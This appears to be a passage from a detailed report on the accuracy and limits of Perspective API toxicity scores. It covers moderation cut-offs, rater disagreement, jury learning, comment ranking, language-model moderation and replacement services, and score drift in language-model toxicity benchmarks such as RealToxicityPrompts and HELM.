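Most of these errors happened because the model did not use information in the text, not because context was missing. Röttger and colleagues deliberately left out anything that a reader could not judge from the sentence alone. For example, a reader can tell that "No Muslim deserves to die" is not an attack on Muslims without seeing the rest of the thread. A better model could help with such sentences, and so could more training examples of the same kind, which the team recommends. The result for implicit derogation looks much better than the miss rates on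 ToxiGen, probably because the HateCheck sentences name the group and are fairly blunt.

The figures describe a model from before the 2021 update, and a cut-off of 0.5 is lower than most sites use. The 2024 audit is more recent, but it reports each category's share of the errors, not an error rate for counterspeech or reclaimed words. Of the harmless texts that Perspective flagged in the sample, 9 percent were counterspeech, none used reclaimed words in the audit's narrow sense, and 23 percent contained a slur in some other harmless use.

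Those percentages don't measure how well Perspective handled counterspeech. If a dataset contains only ten such replies and a service gets all ten wrong, they still make up a small share of its errors. The audit concludes that all five services over-moderate counterspeech and reclaimed slurs. For Perspective, the audit's own sample provides little evidence about reclaimed slurs, and more of the evidence comes from the older HateCheck results.

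There is even less evidence on reclaimed words in languages other than English. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the tests to ten languages and kept the counterspeech tests, but dropped the ones for reclaimed slurs because most of the languages have no direct equivalents.

### An insult in Hindi

A model can also miss an insult because it has not learned the word. *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues, 2021) gives two examples from Perspective. A sentence made up of a common Hindi obscenity, written in Latin letters, and the English words "let it go!" scored 0.10, but it scored 0.97 when the obscenity was replaced with its English equivalent. A sentence containing "presstitutes", an Indian insult for journalists, scored 0.18, but it scored 0.71 when that word was replaced with "prostitutes in the press".

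People in India often mix such words into English posts, so the test was realistic. The team searched 73 million tweets from seven countries, including India, Nigeria and Mexico, for words that were unusually common in high-scoring tweets from one country. They then put each word into 33 template sentences to see whether the word itself raised the score. Several local insults barely raised it, and had turned up in the search only because people used them alongside words that Perspective scored highly. Raters from each country generally found the under-scored insults more offensive than the neutral words, though the pattern was less clear in Nigeria.

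The scores date from 2021 or earlier, before Perspective supported Hindi or Hinglish, so a site that specified the right language may have had better results later. Hartmann and colleagues cite both scores in 2026, but they take them from the 2021 paper, not from a new test.

Altered spelling can lower scores too.

### Incivility in Congress

A low score can be accurate for toxicity but unhelpful to someone looking for something else. Hartmann and colleagues report that Gervais, Dye and Chin (2025) compared Perspective's scores for tweets by members of the United States Congress with human coders' judgements of the tweets' political incivility. The best F1 at any cut-off was 0.33.

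F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either one is low. Because the maximum F1 was 0.33, precision and recall could never both be above 33 percent. If a researcher set the cut-off to find half of the uncivil tweets, precision would be about 25 percent at best, so at least about three in four flagged tweets would be civil.

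How poor this score is depends on how common incivility was. If a fifth of the tweets were uncivil, a rule that flagged every tweet would have 20 percent precision and 100 percent recall, so its F1 would also be 0.33. If only 2 percent were uncivil, the same rule would have an F1 of 0.04, and Perspective would look much better.

Gervais and colleagues tried every cut-off, so a badly chosen one cannot explain the result. The more likely reason is that incivility and toxicity are different concepts. In *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025), for example, the coding instructions for incivility cover insults and profanity, which Perspective is also meant to detect, but they also cover contempt and attacks on an opponent's legitimacy. A senator who calmly writes that the other party has no right to govern is uncivil by this standard, but not rude in a way that a toxicity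 model would detect. Conversely, a tweet that mourns the victims of a racist murder could score fairly high because of the words needed to describe the crime.

Perspective's scores also differed from human ratings of television news. *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (2021) compared the scores with people's ratings of how uncivil the programmes were, and found a correlation of 0.51 for short segments and only 0.29 for whole transcripts. Perspective made PBS, the American public broadcaster, look significantly more uncivil than the cable channel MSNBC, which the human ratings contradicted.

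Researchers have nevertheless often treated toxicity and incivility as the same concept. *Political Elites in the Attention Economy* (2024) states that it is "reasonable to assume" that a toxicity classifier can identify incivility, and uses the classifier Detoxify with a cut-off of 0.82. Frimer, Aujla and colleagues (2022), in *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter*, applied a classifier to 1.3 million tweets by members of Congress and found a 23 percent increase in incivility over a decade. Hartmann and colleagues list that study among those that used a toxicity score to measure a different concept without saying so. Politicians may well have become less civil, but the higher scores could also reflect more swearing.

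A newspaper can run into the same difficulty if its house rules forbid calling political opponents traitors. However far it lowers its TOXICITY cut-off, it will mostly catch more swearing. *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* instead gives OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 a written definition of incivility and a scale from 0 to 3. The score then refers to the researchers' concept, although someone still has to check that the model applies the definition as they would.

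## Decisions that use more than one score, and Perspective's successors

Moving a cut-off reduces either false positives or false negatives but increases the other. To reduce both, a site needs information that a TOXICITY score leaves out, such as the comment's other attributes, how different readers would judge it, the site's own rules, or the rest of the conversation.

### Combining attributes

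Disqus and The Wall Street Journal, two of Perspective's larger users, created "custom combinations of attributes" to suit their needs, according to text from Jigsaw that ModsysML copied into its guide.

Combining scores could help a site avoid flagging friendly swearing. Perspective gave "holy shit, you are perfect!" a TOXICITY score of 0.83, so a rule that flags comments scoring 0.8 or higher would flag it. A site could also require a score of at least 0.5 for INSULT or THREAT before flagging a comment. The table compares this comment with the "just an idiot" remark from Votta's run, using assumed values for unknown scores.

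| | "holy shit, you are perfect!" | "just an idiot" |
|---|---|---|
| TOXICITY | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| INSULT | 0.15 (assumed) | 0.96 |
| THREAT | 0.02 (assumed) | 0.02 (assumed) |
| PROFANITY | 0.90 (assumed) | 0.60 (assumed) |
| Rule with TOXICITY alone | Flags it | Flags it |
| Rule with a second attribute | Publishes it | Flags it |
| Small trained model | 9% likely to be abusive | 90% likely to be abusive |

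The last row comes from a logistic regression, which a site could train on comments that its own moderators have labelled. With made-up weights, the formula might be:

*z* = −4 + 2 × TOXICITY + 5 × INSULT + 6 × THREAT − 1 × PROFANITY

The sigmoid function turns *z* into a probability. *z* is −2.37 for the friendly comment and 2.18 for the insult. PROFANITY has a negative weight because swearing raises the TOXICITY score whether or not the author aims it at anyone. If two comments have the same TOXICITY score and only one contains swearing, the swearing may explain that comment's score, while the other probably scored high for a worse reason.

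All this depends on the assumed INSULT score of 0.15. Perspective might return a higher score, because the comment contains both a swear word and "you". If the score were 0.6, the rule with a second attribute would flag the comment after all, and the small model would put the probability of abuse at 47 percent.

Perspective's worst overestimates often involve friendly swearing. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, the large study of comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, Kumar and colleagues examined 100 comments that Perspective had rated much more toxic than people did. In 82 of them, the cause was profanity that the raters did not mind.

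Requiring a second high score can only remove flags, so it reduces false positives and may add false negatives. ThemeHouse's add-on acts when any one of the chosen attributes reaches the cut-off, which has the opposite effect. A trained model can reduce both kinds of error, but only to the extent that the other attributes contain information that TOXICITY lacks.

### Why six scores are not six opinions

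Perspective's attributes overlap heavily. The same workers rated the same comments for several attributes, and the 2021 model computes every attribute's score from a single vector. If the word "gay" shifts that vector towards abuse, it can raise several scores at once, so a rule that requires two high scores may still flag a harmless comment.

Human raters' labels overlap too. Of the comments that raters in Kumar's study found toxic, 67 percent received the label "insult", 52 percent "profanity", 51 percent "identity attack", 31 percent "threat" and 18 percent "sexual harassment". These add up to 219 percent, so toxic comments had about two labels on average. Comments rated extremely toxic averaged 3.5 labels.

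A formula for averages shows how quickly overlap reduces the value of extra scores. Suppose *k* scores have errors of the same size, and any two errors have a correlation of *r*. Their average is then as reliable as the average of this many independent scores:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

With six scores and a correlation of 0.9, the formula gives 1.09, so the other five scores add almost nothing to the first. With a correlation of 0.3, it gives 2.4. The formula applies to averaging, so it somewhat understates what a trained model can do. A trained model can also use the difference between two scores, which helped with the friendly comment.

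Combining attributes also doesn't help catch a comment that scores low on all of them, such as a veiled insult. Disguised spellings pose a similar problem. Perspective scored "nofuckingbody" at 0.21 and the same letters with spaces at 0.93, and removing the spaces would probably lower the PROFANITY score as well.

People also rarely agree on whether a comment is an insult or a threat, which is a problem for a site that wants separate rules for each. When all five of Kumar's raters considered a comment toxic, they chose identical sets of labels only 0.4 percent of the time.

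### Who calls a comment toxic

Kumar's study also has the most detailed data on how readers differ. Its 17,280 participants each rated 20 of the 107,620 comments, and all five of a comment's raters agreed on its rating in only 15 percent of cases.

The team estimated how each trait changes the odds that someone rates a random comment at least "moderately toxic", with other traits held equal. The table lists the largest statistically significant differences and two smaller ones.

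| Participant | Compared with | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Religion very important | Religion not important | 1.84 |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 |
| Has been a target of toxic content | Has not | 1.48 |
| Advanced degree | High school education | 1.37 |
| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 |
| Aged 18 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.24 |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Not a minority | 1.13 |
| Has seen toxic content online | Has not | 0.78 |

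Men and women did not differ significantly, nor did liberals and conservatives. If half of the people who had never been targets called a comment toxic, about 60 percent of otherwise similar targets would. People who had seen toxic content were less likely to call a comment toxic, at about 44 percent when half of those who had never seen it did. Kumar and colleagues suggest that witnesses may have become desensitised. Participants answered these questions after rating the comments, so the ratings may have influenced their answers.

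### A cut-off for each reader

One response is to let each reader choose a cut-off. Jigsaw tried this with Tune, a 2019 browser extension that hid comments above a toxicity level set by the user. Kumar's team simulated this by asking participants whether they personally wanted to see each comment, then finding the cut-off that gave the highest F1.

| | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| One cut-off for everyone | 37% | 35% |
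| Separate cut-offs by age group (the best grouping) | 44% | 44% |
| A cut-off for each person | 68% | 60% |

Kumar and colleagues describe this as an 86 percent improvement in accuracy for individuals, which overstates the benefit because the common rule is such a poor baseline. At the highest F1, that rule had an accuracy of 37 percent and a precision of 35 percent, which is possible only if it flagged nearly everything. A rule that flagged nothing would therefore have been right about 65 percent of the time, almost as often as the personal cut-offs.

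The figures for personal cut-offs are probably also too high. The team had only about 20 ratings per person and doesn't describe testing the cut-offs on comments it hadn't used to choose them. Anyone who wanted nothing hidden received a cut-off of 1, which is automatically right for that person.

Setting separate cut-offs for groups defined by religion, politics, gender, race or LGBTQ+ identity raised accuracy by at most four percentage points, and in one case lowered it slightly. A reader's tolerance therefore depends mostly on things that these broad categories miss.

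A personal cut-off can reduce both errors for the person who sets it, but a site can't use it to decide which comments to publish. It also leaves the order of the scores unchanged. Someone who enjoys swearing but hates racism can't get what they want from any cut-off if Perspective scores a friendly obscenity above a polite slur.

### Predicting the verdict of a chosen jury

A site that has to make one decision for everybody can still choose whose judgement to follow. A standard classifier follows the people who labelled its training data. In Kumar's dataset, 74 percent of the raters were white, according to *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022). *Jury Learning* proposes a method that lets a site choose openly whose judgement its classifier follows.

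1. The site specifies a jury, for example six women and six men, with four Black members.
2. The program randomly picks 12 people who fit that description from those who labelled the training data.
3. A model predicts how each of them would rate the new comment on a scale from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic), and the program averages the 12 predictions.
4. The program repeats this with many other juries that fit the description and takes the median of their averages.

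Suppose five such juries have averages of 0.8, 1.1, 1.2, 1.2 and 1.5, all calculated without showing the comment to the real people. The median is 1.2. If the site counts anything above 1 as toxic, the verdict is "toxic", and four of the five juries agree.

Gordon and colleagues made these predictions by combining a language model trained on tweets with the kind of system that recommends films. A film service predicts your rating from your past ratings and those of similar viewers. Their model represents the comment, each rater and each group the rater belongs to as separate vectors. They needed the language model because a new comment, unlike a film that others have watched, has no ratings yet.

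On comments not used in training, the model's predictions for individual raters were off by 0.61 points on average. A standard classifier, which makes one prediction for everybody, was off by 0.90. A version given only the raters' groups was off by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from using information about individual raters. This fits Kumar's result that personal cut-offs helped much more than group ones.

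The standard classifier was worst at predicting Black raters' judgements, with an average error of 1.12. Jury learning reduced this to 0.65, close to its error for other groups. In predicting the average rating of a panel of ten, jury learning had an error of 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the standard classifier.

Gordon and colleagues also asked 18 moderators, mostly from the chat platform Discord, to design juries for an imaginary social network. They could analyse 16 of the juries, which had 2.9 times as many non-white members as the original group of raters. These juries changed 14 percent of the verdicts compared with a standard classifier, but some of the changes may have come from the different model rather than the different jurors.

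Choosing a jury changes whose opinion counts as correct, which can change a verdict without improving it. The method mainly addresses errors that come from following the wrong people's labels. If raters who know African American English don't find a greeting offensive, a jury that includes more of them could stop a site from flagging it. This requires a dataset that includes enough such raters and records who they are, but Jigsaw never published that information about Perspective's raters. Even Kumar's large dataset had only 54 raters in the group Gordon's team used to test predictions for Hispanic conservative men.

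The site can also change the jury to suit the subject, for example by adding women when an article is about women's issues. But the model still predicts how jurors would judge each comment without considering the conversation around it.

### Ranking comments by good qualities

Sites usually use moderation scores to decide which comments to hide, but they can also use scores to decide which to show first. Jigsaw developed experimental attributes for this purpose. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) lists seven: nuance, compassion, personal story, reasoning, curiosity, affinity and respect.

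Newer language models made these attributes practical. According to a 2024 report in TIME, reposted on beSpacific, training an AI to detect even simple forms of toxicity used to require millions of labelled examples. Jigsaw built the newer classifiers by adapting Google's language model PaLM 2, using thousands of comments for each. Like TOXICITY, each classifier was trained to predict the share of raters who thought a comment had the attribute.

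The classifiers for constructiveness (AUC 0.857), curiosity (0.873) and personal stories (0.957) were less accurate than the one for toxicity. Personal stories are easier to recognise than the other two. Jigsaw defined a constructive comment as one that makes specific or well-reasoned points without disrespect or provocation.

In *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity*, Jigsaw researchers Saltz, Jalan and Acosta (2024) tested three of the attributes on 460 American news readers. Each participant saw ten comments on a New York Times restaurant guide and ten on a political opinion piece. One group saw comments in the website's order, and the others saw the comments that scored highest for constructiveness, curiosity or personal stories.

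The table shows average ratings for the political article. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the website's order.

| What participants rated | Website's order | Constructiveness | Curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative (out of 4) | 2.13 | 2.69* | 2.65* |
| Trustworthy (out of 4) | 1.89 | 2.35* | 2.33* |
| Interesting (out of 4) | 2.21 | 2.63* | 2.59* |
| Others would treat me with respect (out of 4) | 1.75 | 2.04 | 2.07* |
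| A newcomer would get hostile replies (out of 5) | 4.53 | 4.14* | 4.16* |

Even with the better rankings, participants thought hostile replies were likely. They were also no more likely to say they would visit a similar comment section again. Personal stories made no significant difference to the political comments, and some participants thought they showed bias.

The results were different for the restaurant guide, where constructive comments and personal stories made the discussion seem more informative and nothing else changed significantly. Readers there wanted to know where to eat, and questions from curious commenters didn't help with that. A site would therefore have to choose different qualities for different subjects.

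Saltz and colleagues compared the top ten of 1,317 political comments with ten taken in the website's display order, which they describe elsewhere in the paper as newest first. Almost any sensible selection might beat newest-first order. They did not test an order based on readers' votes, editors' choices or low TOXICITY scores, so it is unclear how much the new attributes add.

Length may also matter, since some participants found the constructive comments exhausting to read. In *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, comments chosen with Perspective's positive attributes were also much longer and more substantial than those chosen for engagement.

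### Six months on real social media

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested similar rankings on people's own feeds in a larger experiment. They recruited 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit around the 2024 American presidential election. A browser extension changed what participants saw on their computers for up to six months.

Two of the five experimental rankings used Perspective. One ranked posts by their average score for positive attributes. The other subtracted from that the average score for negative attributes such as insult, identity attack and moral outrage. A post averaging 0.6 for positive attributes and 0.5 for negative ones would rank above a post averaging 0.2 and 0 in the first ranking, but below it in the second, where they would score 0.1 and 0.2.

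Taken together, the five rankings reduced a measure of hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between participants' feelings towards their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. That is small, but the team estimates that the gap has grown by an average of 0.6 points a year over recent decades.

Of the two Perspective rankings, only the one that subtracted negative attributes had a statistically significant effect on its own. This might mean that moving abuse down matters more than moving good comments up. It might also be chance, since one result can reach significance and another narrowly miss it without any real difference between them.

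Across all five rankings, participants also reported slightly fewer positive experiences. They spent less time on Facebook and Reddit but more on X. Jigsaw partly funded the two Perspective rankings.

Ranking reduces the harm of a false positive, because a wrongly scored comment moves down the page instead of disappearing. It can also push down some abuse that TOXICITY misses, since a sneer without swear words is unlikely to score high for compassion. But it doesn't protect the target of a threat, who may read every reply, and a calmly argued racist comment might score well for reasoning.

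### Giving a language model the rules and the conversation

The methods described so far all score a comment against a quality that somebody defined in advance. A large language model can instead take a site's written rules, the comment and the preceding conversation in a single request, and return a decision with a reason.

A site's rules might allow swearing unless it attacks someone, and forbid threats to visit another user's home. A model given these rules can apply the first one to allow "holy shit, you are perfect!" For "See you at your place tonight. I'm bringing friends.", the site can also give the model the earlier post, so that it can reject the comment if that post contained a woman's address and allow it if the post was a birthday invitation.

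This approach can therefore reduce both false positives and false negatives. It could also help with replies that quote abuse to object to it. But the site has to include the right part of the conversation, and the model has to apply the rule as the site intended.

Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, recommends including the policy document in the request for every decision. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of a talk he gave, the model then has the narrower task of applying a text and is less likely to invent rules. He also saw value in smaller models adapted to moderation, and described a case where a model's reasoning changed his mind. But he warned against treating language models as a cure-all.

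If a site receives a million comments a day, averaging 50 words each, and sends a 1,500-word policy to the model with every comment, the model has to process 1.55 billion words a day, 31 times as many as in the comments themselves. Including the conversation adds more.

A site can save most of this by scoring comments with a cheaper classifier first. In the earlier example with two cut-offs, 50,100 of the million comments fall between them. Sending only those to a language model would reduce the text it processes to about 78 million words a day. But the model would never see the 4,000 abusive comments below the lower cut-off, which are likely to include the polite and context-dependent abuse that it might be best at catching.

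### Services that could replace Perspective

Sites that used Perspective can choose from several kinds of replacement. The closest is Detoxify, a free program from Unitary that a site can run on its own computers. OpenAI offers a moderation service over the internet. Llama Guard from Meta, ShieldGemma from Google and gpt-oss-safeguard from OpenAI (released in October 2025) are language models that anyone can download.

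| | What it looks for | Context | Version | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Jigsaw's kinds of toxicity | The comment alone | A site can keep one copy | Own computers |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 13 fixed categories | Only what the site adds to the text | The model can change behind the same name | Free |
| Llama Guard and ShieldGemma | A policy included in the request | Can include earlier messages | A site can keep one copy, but must also record its policy | Own computers |
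| gpt-oss-safeguard | A policy written by the site | Can include earlier messages | As above | Own computers, with more work per comment because the model reasons before it answers |

Detoxify's developers trained it on data from three of Jigsaw's public competitions, so it shares Perspective's definition of toxicity and many of its faults. Hartmann and colleagues quote a warning in Detoxify's documentation that it scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". Detoxify covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18.

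Like Perspective, OpenAI's service is free and controlled by an outside company, and a site that always requests the latest version may get different results after an update. In the 2024 audit, the service missed nearly as many of the hateful texts in SBIC as Perspective did, but OpenAI may have changed the model since.

The downloadable language models let a site define abuse in its own instructions, which also makes the site responsible for the definition. Hartmann and colleagues point out that people track changes to these instructions no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked changes to its models. If an editor changes "insults" to "serious insults" in a policy without recording it, the site has in effect switched to a different classifier.

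Meta and Google designed Llama Guard and ShieldGemma mainly to check conversations between people and chatbots. Good results on that task do not guarantee good results in a comment section, where people argue, quote each other and joke about the article.

A site can compare its new system with Perspective only until 31 December 2026, unless it has saved old scores. The easiest way to transfer a cut-off is to choose one that flags the same share of comments as before. If Perspective flagged 14,900 of a million comments, the site would flag the 14,900 with the highest new scores. The moderators' workload would stay the same, but the errors might change, because the two systems may flag quite different comments. Moderators would learn most about the change by labelling a sample of the comments on which the systems disagree.

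### Where the cut-off goes when the answer is a verdict

A system that returns "remove" or "allow" has no visible cut-off, but it still trades false positives against misses. The wording of the policy partly determines that trade-off. "Remove insults" will catch more abuse and more harmless teasing than "remove serious insults", and an instruction to allow comments in doubtful cases will reduce false positives but increase misses.

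Another part is in the model itself. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word. If its answer starts with "yes" or "no" to the question of whether a comment breaks the rules, the site can read off both probabilities and turn them into a score:

score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If "yes" has a probability of 0.54 and "no" 0.36, the score is 0.6. A system that returns the more likely answer in effect uses a cut-off of 0.5. A site with access to the probabilities can choose a different cut-off, but it has to check the scores against its own labelled comments, as with Perspective.

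The probability of the verdict is less useful as a score when a model reasons first, because the reasoning has usually settled the verdict already and the probability is close to 0 or 1. The site could instead ask the model several times. If it answers "remove" in 7 out of 10 attempts, the site again has a score of 0.7 and has to decide whether that is enough. Asking ten times makes each decision ten times as expensive.

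Prevalence matters just as much when a language model does the classifying. A model that caught 90 percent of abusive comments and wrongly flagged only 2 percent of acceptable ones would do much better than either cut-off in the example of a million comments. But with 20,000 abusive comments in that million, it would flag 18,000 of them and 19,600 acceptable ones, so more than half of its flags would be wrong. GPT-5.1 had the same difficulty with hateful tweets.

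A verdict can also hide this trade-off from the people responsible for it. Anyone can see that a cut-off of 0.8 is a choice, but the choice is harder to notice when the verdict comes with a fluent explanation, which can make a doubtful decision look certain.

### Meta's move to language models

Large platforms have already started to switch. In January 2025, Meta announced that language models would give a "second opinion" on some content, and in August TikTok said it would replace some moderators with AI systems (Bernard, 2025, *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation*). In March 2026, Meta announced plans to use more advanced models for moderation.

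In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, says language models could reduce wrongful removals, give users better explanations, and improve moderation in languages with little training data. It also expects them to find violations on a scale that older classifiers and human reviewers can't reach, and to spare reviewers some of the worst material.

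Meta's own figures support part of this case. In November 2026, Meta said that in its latest tests the new systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than people when acting on violations and found 10 percent more violations (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). If human reviewers correctly removed 1,000 posts and wrongly removed 100, the new systems would, by Meta's figures, correctly remove 1,100 and wrongly remove 87. Precision would rise from 91 to 93 percent, and the systems would miss fewer violations.

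These are averages, and Meta did not say how many violations both the people and the AI had missed. But employees told The Guardian that the systems often missed nuance, especially in languages other than English, and took down posts that should have stayed up. Some of the remaining teams had half their former staff, and users found it harder to get mistakes corrected.

Both accounts could be true. A system can make fewer mistakes on average but more in Arabic or Swahili, and fewer mistakes can still do more harm if nobody is left to correct them.

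### Objections from opposite directions

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, is mainly worried about wrongful removals. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, a two-part statement for the group, York and McSherry (2026) accept that companies will keep using AI and that it can spare moderators disturbing work. They think newer models might become more accurate, but say it is too early to tell.

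According to EFF, documents leaked from Meta show that algorithms meant to detect terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content "77 percent of the time". This is much more likely to mean that 77 percent of the deletions were wrong, a precision of 23 percent, than that the algorithms deleted 77 percent of all nonviolent Arabic posts, which would be the literal reading and a false positive rate. The figure describes older classifiers, so it is an example of what can go wrong in a less well served language, but it doesn't measure how often language models make the same mistake.

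The concern about languages still applies to the newer systems. The Global Network Initiative's *Navigating AI Moderation and the Risks to Free Expression* reports that language models moderate unevenly across languages because most learn mainly from English. It also warns that a government could press a company to add its preferred rules to a model's written policy, where users might never notice them.

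EFF wants automated systems to help human moderators instead of replacing them. It also asks companies to check their systems regularly for bias, and to let users appeal and explain the context to a person who makes the final decision. Appeals would correct some false positives, but only when the author knows about the removal and is willing to contest it.

Other critics worry more about abuse that the systems miss. CyberWell (2026), an organisation that campaigns against online antisemitism, submitted examples of coded language when the Oversight Board requested comments. In one Instagram video, an AI-generated Hitler dances in front of Auschwitz beside the text "6 million" and a juice box emoji, which stands for "Jews" because "juice" sounds similar. A toxicity model could not easily detect the abuse from the text alone.

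A language model that processes both the image and the text might detect the reference, but only if its training or instructions cover the code. People can invent new codes faster than companies test for them. CyberWell also points out that harmful messages can appear in usernames and audio, and that jokes and disclaimers can make them look harmless.

The Oversight Board lists bias, invented facts, and difficulty with sarcasm, humour and coded language among the known weaknesses of language models. It has had confidential early access to Meta's system and is asking how such systems compare with classifiers and human reviewers, and how outsiders should test them. EFF's proposals would mostly reduce wrongful removals, while CyberWell's would mostly reduce missed violations, so a company can't satisfy both just by making its model stricter or more lenient.

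## Toxicity scores as a measuring instrument for research and language models

Besides helping websites moderate comments, Perspective was used by social scientists and AI developers to measure toxicity. In their work, a wrong score can change a published result or what a language model learns.

### From comment sections to training data

A language model learns to continue text by training on a huge collection of it, mostly from the web. Some of that text is abusive, and the model learns to imitate it. Gehman and colleagues found that 4.3 percent of the documents used to train GPT-2 had a TOXICITY score of 0.5 or more. They scored at least 80 gigabytes of text across this collection and a similar one, far more than people could read.

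Perspective suited such work because it was free, Jigsaw raised quotas on request, and it returned a simple number for each text. Hartmann and colleagues add that Google's name made the tool credible, and that researchers chose it because earlier studies had used it and they wanted comparable results. By this account, Perspective became the standard without anyone showing that it was the best instrument.

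Jigsaw had trained Perspective API on comments, not on web documents or machine-written text. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese et al., 2021), a study from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, warned that using the classifier to grade a model's output went beyond its intended use.

### RealToxicityPrompts and its two measures

RealToxicityPrompts, the dataset that Gehman and colleagues released in 2020, made Perspective part of the usual test for language models. It works as follows.

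1. The team scored sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and drew 25,000 from each quarter of the scale.
2. They cut each sentence in half, used the first half as a prompt and scored it separately. About 22,000 prompts scored 0.5 or more and count as toxic.
3. A model writes 25 continuations of each prompt, each up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) long.
4. Perspective scores the continuations.

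Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more. If the highest scores for three prompts are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, the expected maximum toxicity is 0.5 and the toxicity probability is 33 percent.

For non-toxic prompts, OpenAI's GPT-3 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.52 and a toxicity probability of 50 percent. The second figure is the probability that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic, not the share of all output that is toxic. If every continuation carried the same risk, a risk of 2.7 percent would be enough to produce that figure. At that risk, the probability would be 13 percent with 5 continuations and 94 percent with 100. *Aya Model* (2024), a paper on a multilingual language model, also points out that both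 measures rise with the number of samples, so results are comparable only if that number is the same.

Measuring the worst case makes sense for a product with many users, because they will eventually see its rare outputs. *GLaM* (2021), which used the same prompts to test a Google model, argues that even one toxic suggestion in 100 would be a serious problem for many applications.

The cut-off of 0.5 is lower than most websites use, but it became a convention. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), a replication study with GPT-2, still treats any output that scores 0.5 or more as unsafe to release.

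### How HELM counted toxic text

At its release, HELM, a benchmark from Stanford University, compared 30 language models on accuracy, bias, toxicity and other properties. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) explains that the team chose Perspective because researchers had studied its weaknesses thoroughly, while newer, possibly better detectors were largely unproven. The models produced very little toxic text in ordinary tasks, so the team added separate tests, including 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts.

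HELM's main measure was the toxic fraction, the share of continuations that Perspective classed as toxic. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023) found that HELM differed from the original method in several ways. HELM used 5 continuations per prompt instead of 25, and its settings could make some models write the same continuation five times. It counted identical toxic texts once but still divided by five, so a model that always repeated itself could not have a toxic fraction above 20 percent.

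The published figures suggest that this made the models from Cohere, where Pozzobon and colleagues worked, look less toxic than they were. Cohere's small model wrote at least one toxic continuation for 8.5 percent of toxic prompts, and its toxic fraction was exactly a fifth of that, 1.7 percent. The toxic fraction was close to a fifth for all of Cohere's models, as it would be if each wrote only one distinct text per prompt. In that case, about 8.5 percent of the small model's distinct texts were toxic, the same as the toxic fraction of GPT-J, an open model, although HELM ranked the Cohere model 5th and GPT-J 18th.

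### The same sentences, scored again

In February 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the RealToxicityPrompts sentences with Perspective. The scores differed greatly from those of 2020, although the text was the same.

| Score | Sentences in 2020 | Sentences in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–0.25 | 25,000 | 48,600 |
| 0.25–0.5 | 25,000 | 25,796 |
| 0.5–0.75 | 25,000 | 19,719 |
| 0.75–1 | 25,000 | 5,228 |

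They report that the number of toxic prompts fell by 49 percent, although their counts of 21,744 before and 11,676 after give 46 percent. Only 232 prompts moved from non-toxic to toxic.

Many of the new scores were clearly better. The score for a prompt about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" fell from 0.84 to 0.11. The score for a prompt containing "assloads" rose from 0.14 to 0.60. These changes fit the other evidence that Jigsaw had moved English to its byte-based model, which handles unusual words better.

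But even an update that improves Perspective API can make new scores incomparable with old ones. The expected maximum toxicity of UDDIA, a method for making GPT-2 less toxic, fell from 33.2 to 23.6 percent within months of publication, although its output hadn't changed. Anyone who compared a new method's scores with older published ones could have mistaken the effect of Jigsaw's update for progress. Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement that explained the change, and Jigsaw had said that it couldn't notify users of every update.

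HELM had this problem because it scored each model when it joined the benchmark and kept the result. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the output of all 37 models then in HELM, the toxic fraction changed for 13 models and 24 changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd. An Anthropic model fell five places, although its toxic fraction rose only from 9.3 to 9.5 percent.

### Why a small shift moves so many labels

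A fixed cut-off magnifies the small shifts in score that updates to Perspective API cause, just as it magnifies small differences between groups and languages. Suppose 80 of a language model's 1,000 outputs score 0.5 or more, and 30 of those score between 0.50 and 0.52. If an update to Perspective API lowers every score by slightly more than 0.02, the average barely changes, but the share of outputs counted as toxic falls from 8 to 5 percent.

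Ranking magnifies the shift again when models are close together. In HELM, 20 of the 37 models had toxic fractions between 8 and 11 percent for toxic prompts. Text-curie-001 gained its 12 places when its fraction fell from 10.7 to 9.0 percent. If HELM's sample had the same mix as the full dataset, about 220 of its 1,000 prompts were toxic, with about 1,100 continuations, and the drop amounted to about 19 of them. A different random choice of prompts could have moved a model as far, so the middle of the ranking was not very reliable even before the update.

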